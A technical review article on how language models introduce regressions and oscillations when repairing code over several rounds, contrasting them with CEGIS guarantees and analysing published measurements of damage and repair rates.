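# Regression and oscillation when language models repair code over several rounds

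## Repair loops and why classical synthesis does not lose earlier fixes

In automated program repair, a language model writes a program from a description, a separate tool checks the program and reports any failure, and the model uses the report to write a new version. The loop repeats until the tool finds no more failures or the budget of attempts runs out. Researchers in program synthesis, the field that constructs programs automatically from specifications, were already using this loop in the 2000s, with logical solvers in place of the model. The solver-based loop provably keeps earlier fixes, but the proof depends on conditions that a language model does not meet by itself. Most problems in repair over several rounds occur because one of these conditions is not met.

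A *candidate* is one version of the program. The *verifier* checks each candidate and can be a test suite, a static analyser (which inspects code without running it), a model checker (which explores the states a system can reach) or a solver. A *counterexample* is a concrete input or behaviour on which a candidate violates its specification. The *repair loop* is the cycle of proposing a candidate, checking it, returning feedback and proposing again. A *round* is one pass through the loop after the first candidate.

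A *regression* is a check that passed in one round and fails in a later one. *Oscillation* occurs when a check's result changes and then changes back. A *cycle* is a sequence of two or more candidates that the loop keeps returning to, and a *fixed point* is a candidate that the loop outputs unchanged. A loop can oscillate on one test without entering a cycle, because every program it produces may be new. A loop at a fixed point produces no new regressions because the program no longer changes.

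### The CEGIS algorithm

*Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) describes a compiler for partial programs. The programmer writes a sketch, which is an ordinary program with holes, and a slow but plainly correct version of the same function to serve as the specification. For example, a sketch for isolating the rightmost zero bit of a word x can be `~(x + ??) & (x + ??)`, and the compiler must find that the first hole is 0 and the second is 1. The filled sketch must give the same output as the specification for all inputs, which is what makes the problem hard. The compiler uses two SAT solvers, which find values that make a Boolean formula true or prove that there are none. One solver finds a filling that is right on the few inputs collected so far, and the other searches for an input on which that filling is wrong. *Sketching Concurrent Data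 Structures* (Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík, 2008) generalised the method to concurrent programs under the name counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS.

The algorithm uses a set H of possible programs, a set X of inputs, a specification that determines whether a program is correct on a given input, and a set C of counterexamples, which starts empty.

1. The solver returns a program from H that is right on every input in C. If H contains no such program, the loop stops and reports failure.
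2. The verifier searches X for an input on which this program is wrong. If there is none, the loop stops and returns the program.
3. The loop adds that input to C and goes back to step 1.

The procedure never removes anything from C. (The 2006 version differs in that it starts C with one random input.) Bloem, Egly and colleagues (2016), in *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications*, write the same procedure as a growing formula. It begins as "true", and each counterexample adds a condition with an "and". The conditions from old counterexamples stay in the formula, so a SAT solver could return a program that fails one of them only if the solver had a bug.

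The verifier rejects candidates p₁, p₂, …, in that order, and returns counterexamples x₁, x₂, ….

The first consequence is that no rejected candidate can return. Candidate pᵢ is wrong on xᵢ. The solver produces any later candidate pⱼ when C already contains xᵢ, so pⱼ is right on xᵢ and must differ from pᵢ. Adding xᵢ to C also rules out every other program in H that is wrong on xᵢ. Cycles and fixed points are therefore impossible, and no later candidate can fail on a stored counterexample.

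The second is that the loop ends if H is finite. Bloem and colleagues argue that each rejection removes at least one program from those the solver may still return, so there can be no more rejections than programs. Solar-Lezama and colleagues count inputs instead. The solver's program is right on all of C, so each new counterexample must come from outside C, and with m input bits that can happen at most 2^m times. The loop exits with failure if no program in H is right on all of C, which means that none is right on all of X either.

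Both arguments require only that the counterexamples be genuine, not that the verifier be able to certify a program as correct. In *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, Jha and Seshia (2015) distinguish verifiers that return a counterexample whenever one exists from those that may miss it. A test suite is the weaker kind. Acceptance means only that the program passes the suite, but rejected candidates still cannot return.

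### What the guarantee leaves open

The bounds are a poor guide to how many rounds a loop will take. On the small benchmarks in the 2006 paper, the loop needed between 3 and 511 iterations. The 511 were for a checksum routine with 32 input bits, for which the worst case is about 4.3 billion. A table-based version of the AES cipher, with 32,768 unknown bits, took 655 iterations and about an hour, because each counterexample settled only a few entries of the table. Solar-Lezama and colleagues observed that the number of iterations grew roughly linearly with the number of unknown bits in the program and depended little on the size of the input space. A function that counts the 1-bits in a 16-bit word took 31 iterations with everything left open, and 3 once the programmer had supplied the loop bound and the bit masks.

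If H is infinite, the first consequence still holds but the second does not. Jha and Seshia (2014) note in *Are There Good Mistakes?* that the method may or may not terminate with the correct program in this case. They also found that a verifier that always returns the smallest counterexample makes exactly the same classes of programs learnable as one that returns an arbitrary counterexample.

The guarantee does not cover inputs outside C. Jha and Seshia describe the use of counterexamples in CEGIS as conceptually "an iterative repair process", but the solver does not edit the previous candidate. It solves the enlarged problem afresh, and the new program must be correct on C but need not resemble the old one. Regressions can and do happen in a CEGIS loop that is working perfectly, because the new program may fail on an input that the last candidate handled correctly if that input was never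 stored as a counterexample. A stored input cannot fail a second time. On inputs outside C, a language model that edits an existing program may even be better placed, since the code it leaves alone keeps its behaviour.

### A leap-year function

In the Gregorian calendar, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must also be divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year but 1900 was not. Suppose the first candidate, version A, tests only "divisible by 4". The verifier returns 1900, which A wrongly classes as a leap year. Version B fixes this by adding "and not divisible by 100", but it wrongly classes 2000 as an ordinary year.

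What happens next depends on what the next proposal has to satisfy. Suppose a model receives version B together with a single complaint, that the function should return true for 2000 and returns false. The clause about centuries is plainly responsible. Deleting it is the smallest repair, it deals with the complaint completely, and it produces version A. The verifier then returns 1900, the model puts the clause back, and the loop has entered a cycle of length two. On 1900 the successive results are fail, pass, fail, pass; on 2000 they are pass, fail, pass, fail. Both checks oscillate. Yet every single round succeeded in the sense that it fixed the failure the model was shown, and someone who looked only at whether each repair removed its own bug would record a perfect score. (If the model had handed back B unchanged, the loop would have been at a fixed point instead.)

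The example shows what can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. A model that reproduces the calendar rule from its training data will write the correct function on the first attempt. A model shown only the year 2000 may well add the 400-year exception without further prompting, though nothing in the loop requires it to.

With the same history under CEGIS, C contains 1900 and 2000 after the second rejection, so the solver must return a program that is correct on both. A fails on 1900 and B fails on 2000, so the solver cannot return either program again. If the only other program in H is the full rule, the solver must return it. If H is larger, the solver has more programs to choose from, as the table shows.

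| Candidate | 1900 (ordinary year) | 2000 (leap year) | 2024 (leap year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: divisible by 4 | fail | pass | pass |
| B: divisible by 4 and not by 100 | pass | fail | pass |
| Divisible by 400 | pass | pass | fail |
| Divisible by 4, and either not by 100 or by 400 | pass | pass | pass |

The rule "divisible by 400" is correct on both stored years but wrong on most leap years, including 2024, which A and B both handled correctly. A solver that returns this rule has therefore caused a regression without breaking any rule of CEGIS. The verifier can then return 2024 as a counterexample, and once the loop stores it, every later candidate must handle that year correctly.

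A solver can also go wrong more slowly, by listing exceptions one at a time. "Divisible by 4, except 1900" is correct for both stored years but fails on 2100. "Except 1900 and 2100" fails on 2200. Each candidate is new and correct on every counterexample found so far, so the guarantee holds. But a solver that continues this way never finishes if the function has to handle every future year. If the function has to handle only the years from 1 to 9999, the solver finishes after 75 exceptions, with a function that is correct but hard to maintain.

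The loop also needs a minimum number of counterexamples, whichever solver it uses. Jha and Seshia prove that for a finite set of programs this minimum is at least the set's *teaching dimension*, the number of examples a teacher must reveal, in the worst case, to single out one program from all the others. For the set that contains A, B and the full rule, the teaching dimension is two. A differs from the full rule only on century years that 400 does not divide, and B differs from it only on years that 400 does divide, so no single year can rule out both. A model that receives one year at a time, with no record of the previous one, therefore can't identify the full rule from the examples alone and must already know it.

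### A language model in the solver's place

Replacing the solver with a language model keeps the loop's structure but no longer guarantees that every new candidate is correct on all of C, which the proof requires. The model may not receive the earlier counterexamples, or it may receive them and still write a program that fails on them.

Some repair loops don't show the model earlier counterexamples, because of how the loop is designed and regardless of how good the model is. This happens when a loop builds a fresh prompt in each round from the current program and its latest failure. It also happens when a loop runs the entire test suite every time but shows the model only the tests that currently fail. Version B fails on 2000 and passes on 1900, so the report lists only 2000 and omits the test that was fixed a round ago. A loop that keeps the whole conversation does show the old counterexamples,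 until the conversation becomes too long for the model to take in.

When the old counterexamples are missing, only the text of the current program can preserve an earlier fix. B's century clause is the only remaining trace of 1900, and nothing in the code records why the clause is there. Jha and Seshia's 2014 model has a similar limit, since the learner computes its next candidate only from the previous candidate, the newest counterexample and one new example of correct behaviour. Their 2015 paper compares learners with finite memory to learners that store every example. There is a family of targets that only the second kind can learn.

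The leap-year problem is similar to the one in the proof, but smaller. The target is either an infinite set of powers of two or a finite set of numbers that includes at least one of the form 3·2^p. As long as only powers of two arrive, the learner must at some point settle on an infinite set. One more power of two that fits this set does not change the learner's state. If a number of the form 3·2^p then arrives, the target must be finite, and the learner has to decide whether the extra power of two belongs to it. Its state is the same whether or not the extra number came, so it gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in one of them. The theorem concerns what any learner could achieve in the long run on infinite families, so how often a particular model drops a particular fix has to be measured.

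For a SAT solver, a counterexample is a condition the answer must meet, whereas for a language model it is text in the prompt that makes some programs more likely and others less likely but rules none out. A model that has both 1900 and 2000 in its prompt can still write version A. If no program of the permitted form is right on all of C, a solver proves it and stops, but a language model ordinarily writes another program. In *Neuro Symbolic Reasoning for Planning*, Jha, Jha and colleagues (2023) put GPT-4 and several other language models into a CEGIS loop and argued that adding counterexamples to the prompt "eventually drives them to a correct solution". That is a theorem for a solver with a finite candidate space, but for language models it is a hypothesis that has to be tested on each model.

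Both losses were already present in a system with a much smaller neural network. In *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis*, Polgreen, Abboud and Kroening (2020) trained a network on about 29 million random programs to propose loop invariants, which are conditions that stay true through every pass of a program's loop. Their system keeps a limited number of counterexamples and discards older ones as new ones come in. Before calling the verifier, it checks the network's most likely proposals against the stored examples. If none satisfies every example, it sends the verifier the one that satisfies the most. Polgreen and colleagues acknowledge that the synthesis loop may never terminate.

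They discarded counterexamples because turning one into a training-style example sometimes requires guessing the correct output, and wrong guesses can accumulate until no single invariant fits them all. A strict solver would then report failure on a problem that has a solution. A repair loop with a faulty test in its suite has the same problem, because keeping every counterexample is sound only if the counterexamples are correct. The system lacks a guarantee that its loop ends, but such a guarantee would not ensure that the loop ends within the time limit. With a limit of 600 seconds per problem, the system still solved 21 benchmarks, against 12 for the same network without counterexamples and 23 for a conventional CEGIS implementation. Five of its 21 were problems that the conventional implementation failed to solve.

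In the log of a real repair loop, the two causes can usually be told apart by checking whether the input that fails the regressed check was in that round's prompt. If it was missing, the model had no instruction to preserve that behaviour; otherwise, the model had the instruction and did not follow it. Some regressions have neither cause, because the check had never failed before and so had never become a counterexample. CEGIS itself would have allowed those. The two causes need different remedies. Accumulation, showing the model every counterexample found so far in every round, removes the first cause but not the second. An acceptance check, a rule outside the model that rejects any candidate failing a stored counterexample or an earlier test, stops the loop from adopting version A a second time, but the model can still propose A in every remaining round.

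## How often a repair breaks something that worked

To measure how often repairs break something that worked, researchers have to record the result of every check in every round and compare each round with the one before. Few do this. Most report the share of programs that are correct after the first attempt and at the end, and both figures can look good even when repairs cause previously passing checks to fail.

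### Scores that cannot fall

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) shows how much a final pass rate leaves out. On 50 problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, Qwen3 32B goes from 8% correct on the first attempt to 10% at the end, but the results table gives no rates for the rounds in between. In an example from another benchmark, a problem that counts as one success in a pass rate took the model Scout four attempts: a program with a type error, one that failed an assertion, another with a type error, and finally a correct one.

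Many loops also stop as soon as a candidate passes, and *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) includes this in its definition of a repair loop. Such a loop never asks the model to edit a correct program, so its records can't show how often editing one would break it. An edit can still make a passing test fail before the loop stops, because a candidate that fails two tests may pass thirty others.

Another common measure is the best-so-far score, the highest pass rate that any candidate has reached up to a given round. If a program passes 25 of 30 checks in round two and 20 in round three, its best-so-far score after round three is still 25 of 30. The score therefore cannot fall, even when a repair breaks code that worked.

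Reporting each round's raw score is better, but it can also hide losses. In the leap-year example, versions A and B each get two of the three years right. If a loop alternates between them, its raw and best-so-far scores both stay flat, although the results of two of the three checks change in every round. An average over many programs hides even more losses, because one program's gain cancels another's loss.

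### Regressions in infrastructure code

Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, tracked individual checks for infrastructure code, the files that describe the servers, storage, networks and permissions a cloud provider should set up. They note that earlier work on repairing such code reported only best-so-far scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote files in the Terraform language for 458 scenarios on Amazon's cloud. After each attempt, one tool checked the syntax and a static analyser, Checkov, checked the security settings. The model then received a summary of the errors and wrote a new version, up to five times. It did not receive a list of the checks the previous version had passed. Data collection began in December 2024, so both models are now old.

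The prompts contained the task alone, worked examples, examples with written reasoning, or passages retrieved from security documentation. Each combination of prompt and sampling temperature ran once. Agyekum and Santos analysed 5,968 timelines, each of which is the sequence of versions for one scenario under one configuration. They compared the results of 30 security checks for each of 4,440 transitions, which are pairs of consecutive versions that both have Checkov results.

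Checkov applies a check to every resource of the relevant kind, so the same check can pass for one resource and fail for another in the same version. Agyekum and Santos therefore count regressions in two ways. Under the inclusive count (their "standard" mode), a check regresses if it passes for at least one resource in one version and fails for at least one in the next. Under the strict count, it must pass for every resource it covers in the first version and fail for every one in the second. The first row of the table is their example, in which two storage buckets should both be encrypted, and the other rows follow from their definitions.

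| Encrypted before the round | Encrypted after the round | Inclusive count | Strict count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both buckets | One bucket | regression | no regression |
| Both buckets | Neither bucket | regression | regression |
| One bucket | Neither bucket | regression | no regression |
| One bucket | The same bucket | regression | no regression |

The inclusive count records a regression in the last row, although nothing has changed. It would do so even if the model had improved the code, for example by encrypting two of the three buckets instead of one. The strict count misses the real losses in the first and third rows. The true figure lies between the two counts.

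| | Inclusive count | Strict count |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines with at least one regression | 823 (13.8%) | 194 (3.3%) |
| Transitions with at least one regression | 1,103 (24.8%) | 231 (5.2%) |
| Regressions in total | 2,639 | 282 |

Agyekum and Santos defend 3.3% as the conservative figure and attribute the other 76% of flagged timelines to ambiguity between resources. They acknowledge that the strict count misses partial losses, so some of that 76% must be real regressions.

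Both percentages of timelines are also low because a timeline without a transition cannot contain a regression. There were 4,440 transitions across 5,968 timelines, so at least 1,528 timelines had none. Among timelines with at least one transition, the share with a regression is therefore at least 18.5% under the inclusive count and 4.4% under the strict one.

The choice of count also affects how the models compare. Model names are available only for the runs with retrieved documentation. In those runs, under the inclusive count, 1.9% to 4.7% of Gemini's timelines contain regressions, depending on the temperature, compared with 32.6% to 41.2% of Mistral's. Under the strict count, neither model has any regressions in 2,226 timelines. All 194 strict cases come from the other prompts, where they make up 45% of the timelines flagged under the inclusive count. Agyekum and Santos suggest that the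 retrieved passages lead the model to write more resources while keeping individual settings stable, but they did not test this.

The mix of affected checks also differs between the two counts. Access control accounts for 38.5% of regressions under the inclusive count but 9.2% under the strict one, because a scenario about permissions usually produces several roles and policies for one check to cover. Network settings make up the largest share of the strict count, at 42.6%.

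### What happens in the rounds that lose a check

Agyekum and Santos used a program to compare the two versions of the code in each transition with a regression and classify the change. It labelled 79.0% of the changes as restructuring, meaning that the number of resource blocks changed by at least two or that a type of resource appeared or disappeared. Another 15.5% were small edits that changed the result of a check, and 3.6% were deletions of a security setting. The program looks for restructuring first, so a rewrite that also deletes an encryption setting counts as restructuring. Nobody compared its labels with human judgement. Agyekum and Santos also don't report how often the model restructured the code without causing a regression, so the 79% doesn't establish that restructuring caused the regressions.

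The size of the edits is better evidence, because the figures cover transitions both with and without a regression. The model changed 140 lines on average in transitions with a regression and 54 in those without. An average of 11.6 check results changed in rounds with a strict regression, against 2.4 in rounds without one, although these counts include the regressions themselves. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) found a much weaker link when GPT-4o repeatedly revised Python and Java programs. The correlation between the amount of changed code and the growth in vulnerabilities was between 0.07 and 0.16, depending on the type of request. Part of the difference may come from Terraform, where a large rewrite often adds resources and each added resource can fail a check.

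Most regressions occur early, with 769 of the 2,639 in the first round, because most timelines are still running then. The share of transitions with a regression, however, rises from 22.8% in the first round to 26.6% in the second and 29.5% in the third, then falls to 20.8% by the fifth. Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after the third round.

The average raw pass rate rises from 73.2% for the first version to 83.4% in round four, then falls to 82.6% in round five. Agyekum and Santos present this dip as a loss that best-so-far scores hide, but it is weak evidence because the two averages cover different timelines. Round four has 1,393 scanned versions and round five has 1,029. A timeline leaves the loop once its code passes every check, so the average could fall simply because the harder scenarios remain. The comparison of individual checks avoids this problem because it always compares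 a version with its own predecessor.

In 967 of the 2,639 regressions (36.6%), the check passed again in a later round of the same timeline. Four fifths of these recoveries came in the next round. Under the strict count, 44.0% of regressions recovered. Regressions in the last round had no chance to recover, so these figures understate how many would recover if the loop ran longer.

A CEGIS loop would protect checks that had failed and then been fixed, but not checks that had passed since the first version. Agyekum and Santos do not separate the two groups, so it isn't known how many of these losses CEGIS would have prevented. The feedback listed only current errors, so it protected neither group.

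### An oscillation figure that does not fit

Agyekum and Santos also report that checks oscillate in 1,698 timelines, or 28.5%. Every oscillation includes a change from pass to fail, yet only 823 timelines have regressions under the inclusive count. At least 875 timelines would therefore have to oscillate without regressing. The counts also conflict for one check on permission policies, which oscillates in 925 timelines but has only 298 recorded regressions in total.

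The paper does not explain the discrepancy. Agyekum and Santos say the oscillation rate is the same under both counts because it does not depend on how they treat multiple resources. Ambiguity between resources could not account for the excess, because the inclusive count already covers any check that passes for at least one resource in one version and fails for at least one in the next.

Skipped rounds are a likelier explanation. Suppose a check passes in round one, round two has no scan result, and the check fails in round three. The loss does not fall within a transition, so the regression count excludes it, but a script that reads only the available results would see a pass followed by a fail. The study's numbers are consistent with this explanation. Its table of pass rates covers 12,826 scanned versions in at most 5,968 timelines, which gives at least 6,858 pairs of successive scanned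 versions, or 2,418 more than the 4,440 transitions. At most 36% of those extra pairs would need to contain a loss to account for the 875 timelines. That is higher than the 24.8% for ordinary transitions, but the versions in a pair with a gap are two or more edits apart.

Agyekum and Santos write that only syntactically valid code goes through the security scan, but they also describe 1,449 of the 4,440 transitions as starting from a version with invalid syntax. These statements seem to conflict, because a transition needs scan results on both sides. They also warn that some timelines may mix versions from separate runs, in which case a check can appear to flip because the runs produced different programs. Their replication package contains the analysis scripts and a subset of the raw logs, so the oscillation count could be tested directly by rerunning it on consecutive scanned versions alone.

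Without such a test, 28.5% is not a usable estimate of oscillation. The 967 recoveries are a better basis for an estimate, because a regression that later recovers is an oscillation by definition. Within the counted transitions, oscillation of either kind can occur only in the timelines that contain a regression, which number 823 (13.8%).

### When no checker reports back

*Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) began with ten C and Java programs in which static analysers and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities. It gave GPT-4o each program with each of four requests: make it faster, add features, improve its security, or simply improve it. Each output became the input for the next round, and ten rounds produced 400 versions in total. Static analysers and a manual review assessed every version, but the model never saw the results. The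 experiment therefore measures how well a model revising code without feedback preserves properties that the prompt doesn't point out.

The average number of vulnerabilities rose from 2.1 in the first versions to 4.7 in those from rounds three to seven and 6.2 in those from rounds eight to ten. Requests for features led to 158 distinct vulnerabilities over the experiment, requests for speed to 124, open-ended requests to 67 and requests for better security to 38. In one case, GPT-4o was asked to speed up a memory allocation function and removed the bounds checks in the first round. By the seventh round it had written its own memory pool, which let the program use memory it had already released.

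The figure most often quoted from this paper, a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, appears in the abstract. The results tables break down critical vulnerabilities by type of request, not by round, so they do not show how Shukla and colleagues calculated the figure.

In a similar experiment, Chen, Bian and colleagues ran 96 chains of ten rounds with GPT-4o. When they counted vulnerabilities of every severity, 43.7% of the chains ended with more than they started with. They then ran three other models and counted only critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. The share was 10.5% for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. These lower shares don't establish progress between generations of models, because the narrower count could also explain them.

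For the same three models, between 96% and 98% of single rounds brought no increase. If increases were spread evenly, a model with a 3% chance per round would still have at least one increase in about a quarter of its ten-round chains. Fewer chains than that ended above their starting point, which could be because later rounds undid some of the increases or because the increases clustered in a few chains. When Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the code for reliability problems, such as unfinished methods and resources the program never releases, it found more at the end than at the start in 42.5% to 52.5% of the chains.

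### Two rounds of small patches

*Detect-Repair-Verify for Securing LLM-Generated Code* (Cheng, 2026) reports the lowest rates. Cheng built the same course-management web application in Python, JavaScript and PHP. The three versions initially passed all 37 of their functional tests and failed all 26 of their security tests. ChatGPT-5 and GLM-5 then tried to fix each security failure, using the failing test and the relevant code. They had to make the smallest sufficient change, edit only the provided files and add no dependencies. A second round followed only if the first patch failed verification.

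After one round, the two models had fixed 16 of 52 failures (26 for each model) and broken no functional tests. With a second round available, they fixed 40 and broke three functional tests. "Almost no regressions" is a fair description of three broken tests out of 74 results, counting the suite once for each model, but not of regressions in three of the six combinations of model and language. Measured against the 40 successful security fixes, the regression rate is 7.5%.

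The design makes other kinds of regression hard or impossible to detect. Every security test failed at the start, so repairs had no working security behaviour to break, and Cheng acknowledges that this baseline makes newly introduced security failures hard to measure. After each patch, the loop reran only the functional suite and the one security test that the patch was meant to fix, so it would not detect when a patch for one vulnerability reopened another that an earlier patch had closed.

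The restrictions alone may not explain the low rate, because ChatGPT-5 and GLM-5 are newer than the models in the infrastructure study and Cheng did not run them without the limits on edit size. The experiment was also too short to show whether the damage, which first appeared in the second round, would have kept growing.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

Newer models can still have high regression rates. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 100 tasks from real Python repositories, with up to 20 rounds per task. In each round, one agent examined the failing tests and wrote up to five requirements, and a second agent implemented them. Most models completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a test that had passed before. Only two, both from the Claude Opus series, did so on more than half. The agents were adding months of development to a codebase,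 so each round involved much more than repairing one fault.

| Study | Models | What the model received | Rounds | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agyekum and Santos | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral Large | current errors | up to 5 | timelines that lost at least one security check | 3.3% to 13.8% |
| Shukla and colleagues | GPT-4o | a request to improve the code | 10 | growth in critical vulnerabilities by round 5 | 37.6% |
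| Chen, Bian and colleagues | GPT-4o | a request to improve the code | 10 | chains that ended with more vulnerabilities | 43.7% |
| Cheng | ChatGPT-5, GLM-5 | one failing test and the relevant code | up to 2 | functional test results lost | 3 of 74 |
| Chen, Xu and colleagues | 20 models | requirements based on failing tests | up to 20 | tasks that lost at least one test | over 75% for most models |

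Agyekum and Santos compare their 13.8% with the 37.6% from Shukla and colleagues and describe the rate for infrastructure code as lower, but they warn that the different measures limit the comparison. The warning matters more than the comparison, because the 13.8% is a share of timelines and the 37.6% is the growth of a total. If ten programs have ten critical vulnerabilities between them and one program gains four more, the total grows by 40% but only 10% of the programs get worse.

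The number of rounds matters as much as the unit. Suppose every round has the same, independent chance of a regression. At the strict rate of 5.2% per transition, about a third of tasks would get through 20 rounds without one. At the inclusive rate of 24.8%, fewer than one in a hundred would. The results of Chen, Xu and colleagues mostly fall between these two values, so a gap as large as the one between 3.3% and 75% could arise even if the models in both studies were equally likely to cause a regression in any single round. Real rounds are not independent, and the tasks differ in size and difficulty, so the calculation shows only how much the number of rounds alone can affect the result.

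A more comparable measure would divide the checks lost in a round by the checks that were passing before it. A program with 500 passing tests has more that can break than one with five, and the share of affected programs doesn't reflect this difference. Cheng's figure of three losses in 74 is close to this measure, although it covers up to two rounds and many separate patches. Agyekum and Santos publish the number of regressions but not the number of checks that were passing before each transition, which their logs should contain.

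## Cycles and repeated programs

In the leap-year example, the loop alternates between versions A and B because each repair undoes the one before. If decoding is deterministic (the same prompt always produces the same output) and the prompt depends only on the current program, a loop that returns to an earlier program will repeat the same sequence from there. Each program is then a function of the previous one, Cₙ₊₁ = f(Cₙ). If program 7 is identical to program 4, program 8 must be identical to program 5, and the loop repeats programs 4, 5 and 6 for as long as it runs. If program 5 is identical to program 4, the loop has reached a fixed point.

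Adding a verifier doesn't necessarily change this. If a test suite always reports the same failure for the same program, the prompt still depends only on the program, and a repeat still traps the loop. With random sampling, the same program can lead to different next programs. The loop is then a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next program depends only on the current one. Such a loop can leave a program it has returned to, although it may come back often. A repeat also doesn't necessarily trap the loop if the prompt includes earlier attempts, because the prompt then changes from round to round even when the program does not.

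A limit on output length makes the number of possible programs finite, so a deterministic loop must eventually repeat itself. But that number is so large that its being finite does not guarantee a repeat within the first hundred rounds. Oscillating checks, such as those in Agyekum and Santos's Terraform files, are not by themselves evidence of a cycle.

### Repairing programs blind

Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, ran loops of this kind for up to 100 rounds. They randomly chose 20 competitive programming problems from the CodeContests+ dataset, with 40 user-submitted C++ programs for each, some correct and some not. The median program was about 40 lines long. A program counted as correct if it passed all the hidden tests for its problem, and problems had 23 hidden tests on average. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both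 small and now old.

In each round, the model received the current program and a request to fix it, with a warning that the program might or might not contain bugs. The prompt included no test results or earlier versions. It also left out the problem statement, so the model had to infer the program's purpose from the code.

Wang-Lin and colleagues compared two edit formats. With search-and-replace edits, the model reasoned for a few sentences, named the most important bug and wrote one block containing the lines to find and their replacements. With whole-file edits, it wrote only the entire corrected program. The formats therefore differ in both the size of the edit and how much the model reasons before editing. The researchers tested each format at temperature 0, which makes decoding deterministic, and at 0.7, which adds randomness.

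The *repair rate* α is the chance that a round turns an incorrect program correct, and the *damage rate* β is the chance that it turns a correct one incorrect. The table groups the runs by whether the user's original program was correct. Both rates can be measured in either group, because a program that starts correct can break and then be repaired.

| Model and edit format | Original program | α, temp. 0 | β, temp. 0 | α, temp. 0.7 | β, temp. 0.7 |
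|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, search-and-replace | correct | 6.2% | 29.3% | 2.0% | 21.6% |
| Gemini, search-and-replace | incorrect | 2.3% | 26.1% | 0.7% | 18.7% |
| Gemini, whole-file | correct | 4.0% | 16.5% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Gemini, whole-file | incorrect | 10.1% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen, search-and-replace | correct | 4.1% | 42.4% | 0.5% | 19.0% |
| Qwen, search-and-replace | incorrect | 0.4% | 44.0% | 0.0% | 39.1% |
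| Qwen, whole-file | correct | 1.6% | 9.9% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Qwen, whole-file | incorrect | 1.9% | 6.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Wang-Lin and colleagues conclude that these models damage correct programs at a higher rate than they repair incorrect ones. This holds for 15 of the 16 pairs of rates. The exception is Gemini at temperature 0 when it rewrote whole files that started out incorrect. The gap is widest for search-and-replace edits, where the damage rate is at least 18% and the repair rate is at most 7%.

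### The long-run share of correct programs

Let p be the share of programs that are correct before a round. The round keeps a fraction 1 − β of these and repairs a fraction α of the rest, so the share afterwards is

p′ = (1 − β)p + α(1 − p).

The share stops changing when repairs and damage balance, at α(1 − p) = βp. Solving for p gives the long-run share, p* = α/(α + β). Each round multiplies the distance from p* by 1 − α − β.

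For Gemini's search-and-replace edits to programs that started correct, α = 0.062 and β = 0.293 at temperature 0, so p* = 0.062/0.355, or about 17%. If every program is correct at the start, the predicted share of correct programs is 71% after one round, 52% after two, 27% after five and under 19% after ten. If no program is correct at the start, the predicted share rises toward the same 17%.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same formula and tested it on eight models and eight datasets, including HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They put each question to the model again for five rounds and found that rates estimated from a single round gave curves close to the measured accuracy. They call the limit an upper bound, which is correct only when accuracy starts below it, since accuracy that starts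 above the limit falls towards it. If an oracle prevents correct answers from being changed, β is zero and the formula predicts that accuracy rises to 100%.

A single round helps on average only if the share of programs that are already correct is below the long-run share, p*. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, writes the condition as α > βp/(1 − p). The multiplier p/(1 − p) is 3 when 75% of the answers are correct and 19 when 95% are. At 95%, a round with a damage rate of 1% must repair 19% of the wrong answers to break even, and no repair rate can offset a damage rate above 5.3%. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) makes the same point about reasoning models that already answer most questions correctly.

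### Why the rates are not constant

The formula assumes that the chance of breaking is the same for every correct program in every round, and that the chance of being repaired is the same for every incorrect one. The rates would then not depend on whether the original program was correct, but in Wang-Lin and colleagues' data they do. For Gemini's search-and-replace edits at temperature 0, the long-run share is 17% using the rates from programs that started correct and 8% using the rates from programs that started incorrect. For whole-file edits, the shares are 20% and 58%.

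One possible reason is that a bug the model has just introduced is easier to remove than a bug in a user's submission, which may need a different algorithm. That would fit the search-and-replace results, where repairs are more common in runs that started correct. It would not explain Gemini's whole-file results, where repairs are less common in those runs.

Rates measured early in a loop can also mislead because programs differ in how easily they break. Suppose a model breaks half of the correct programs in the first round, never changes the other half and never repairs anything. Half of the initially correct programs then stay correct forever, but the formula predicts that eventually none will, because the damage rate in the first round is 50% and the repair rate is zero. Similarly, once a deterministic loop reaches a correct fixed point, the damage rate for that program is zero.

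Wang-Lin and colleagues' stopping rule adds to the problem. At temperature 0, they stopped a run as soon as a program repeated, so a program that the model left alone contributed one round to the rates, while one that it kept editing could contribute dozens. With random sampling, runs could continue to the limit of 100 rounds, which gave stable programs more weight. This may partly explain why Gemini's damage rate for whole-file edits to initially correct programs was 16.5% at temperature 0 and only 1.5% at 0.7. The 17% is therefore the level at which repairs and damage would balance if the measured rates held, not a prediction of how many programs would be correct after 100 rounds.

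The rates depend on the prompt as well as the model. Reitich had a model revise 357 Python programs that already passed their tests, and the model broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included material another model had written to help, it broke 100 of them. In Reitich's arithmetic experiments, using a single pair of rates for all problems could also give poor predictions when the mix of simple and complex problems changed.

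### Fixed points and cycles

A fixed point doesn't always mean that the model has found the program free of bugs. Wang-Lin and colleagues distinguish four ways in which search-and-replace edits can produce one:

- The model reports that there are no bugs.
- The model reports a bug, but its replacement is identical to the original lines.
- The lines it wants to replace do not occur in the program, so the edit has no effect.
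- Its output breaks down into repetition, often of comments.

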